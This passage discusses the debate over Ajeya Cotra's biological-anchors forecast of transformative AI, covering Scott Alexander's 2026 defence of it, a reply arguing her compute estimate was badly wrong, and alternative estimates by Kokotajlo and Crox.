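In February 2026, Scott Alexander concluded on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that most of Cotra's assumptions had held up better than those of her challengers. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the required computation is the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Nobody can be sure she did until a transformative system exists. The reply also points out that Kokotajlo, who praised her framework, improved on it by discarding the biological anchors and making his own estimate of the requirement. Crox did something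 similar when he worked backwards from the share of AI research that existing systems could automate. Forecasters in 2020 turned to brains largely because they had no systems capable enough for that calculation.
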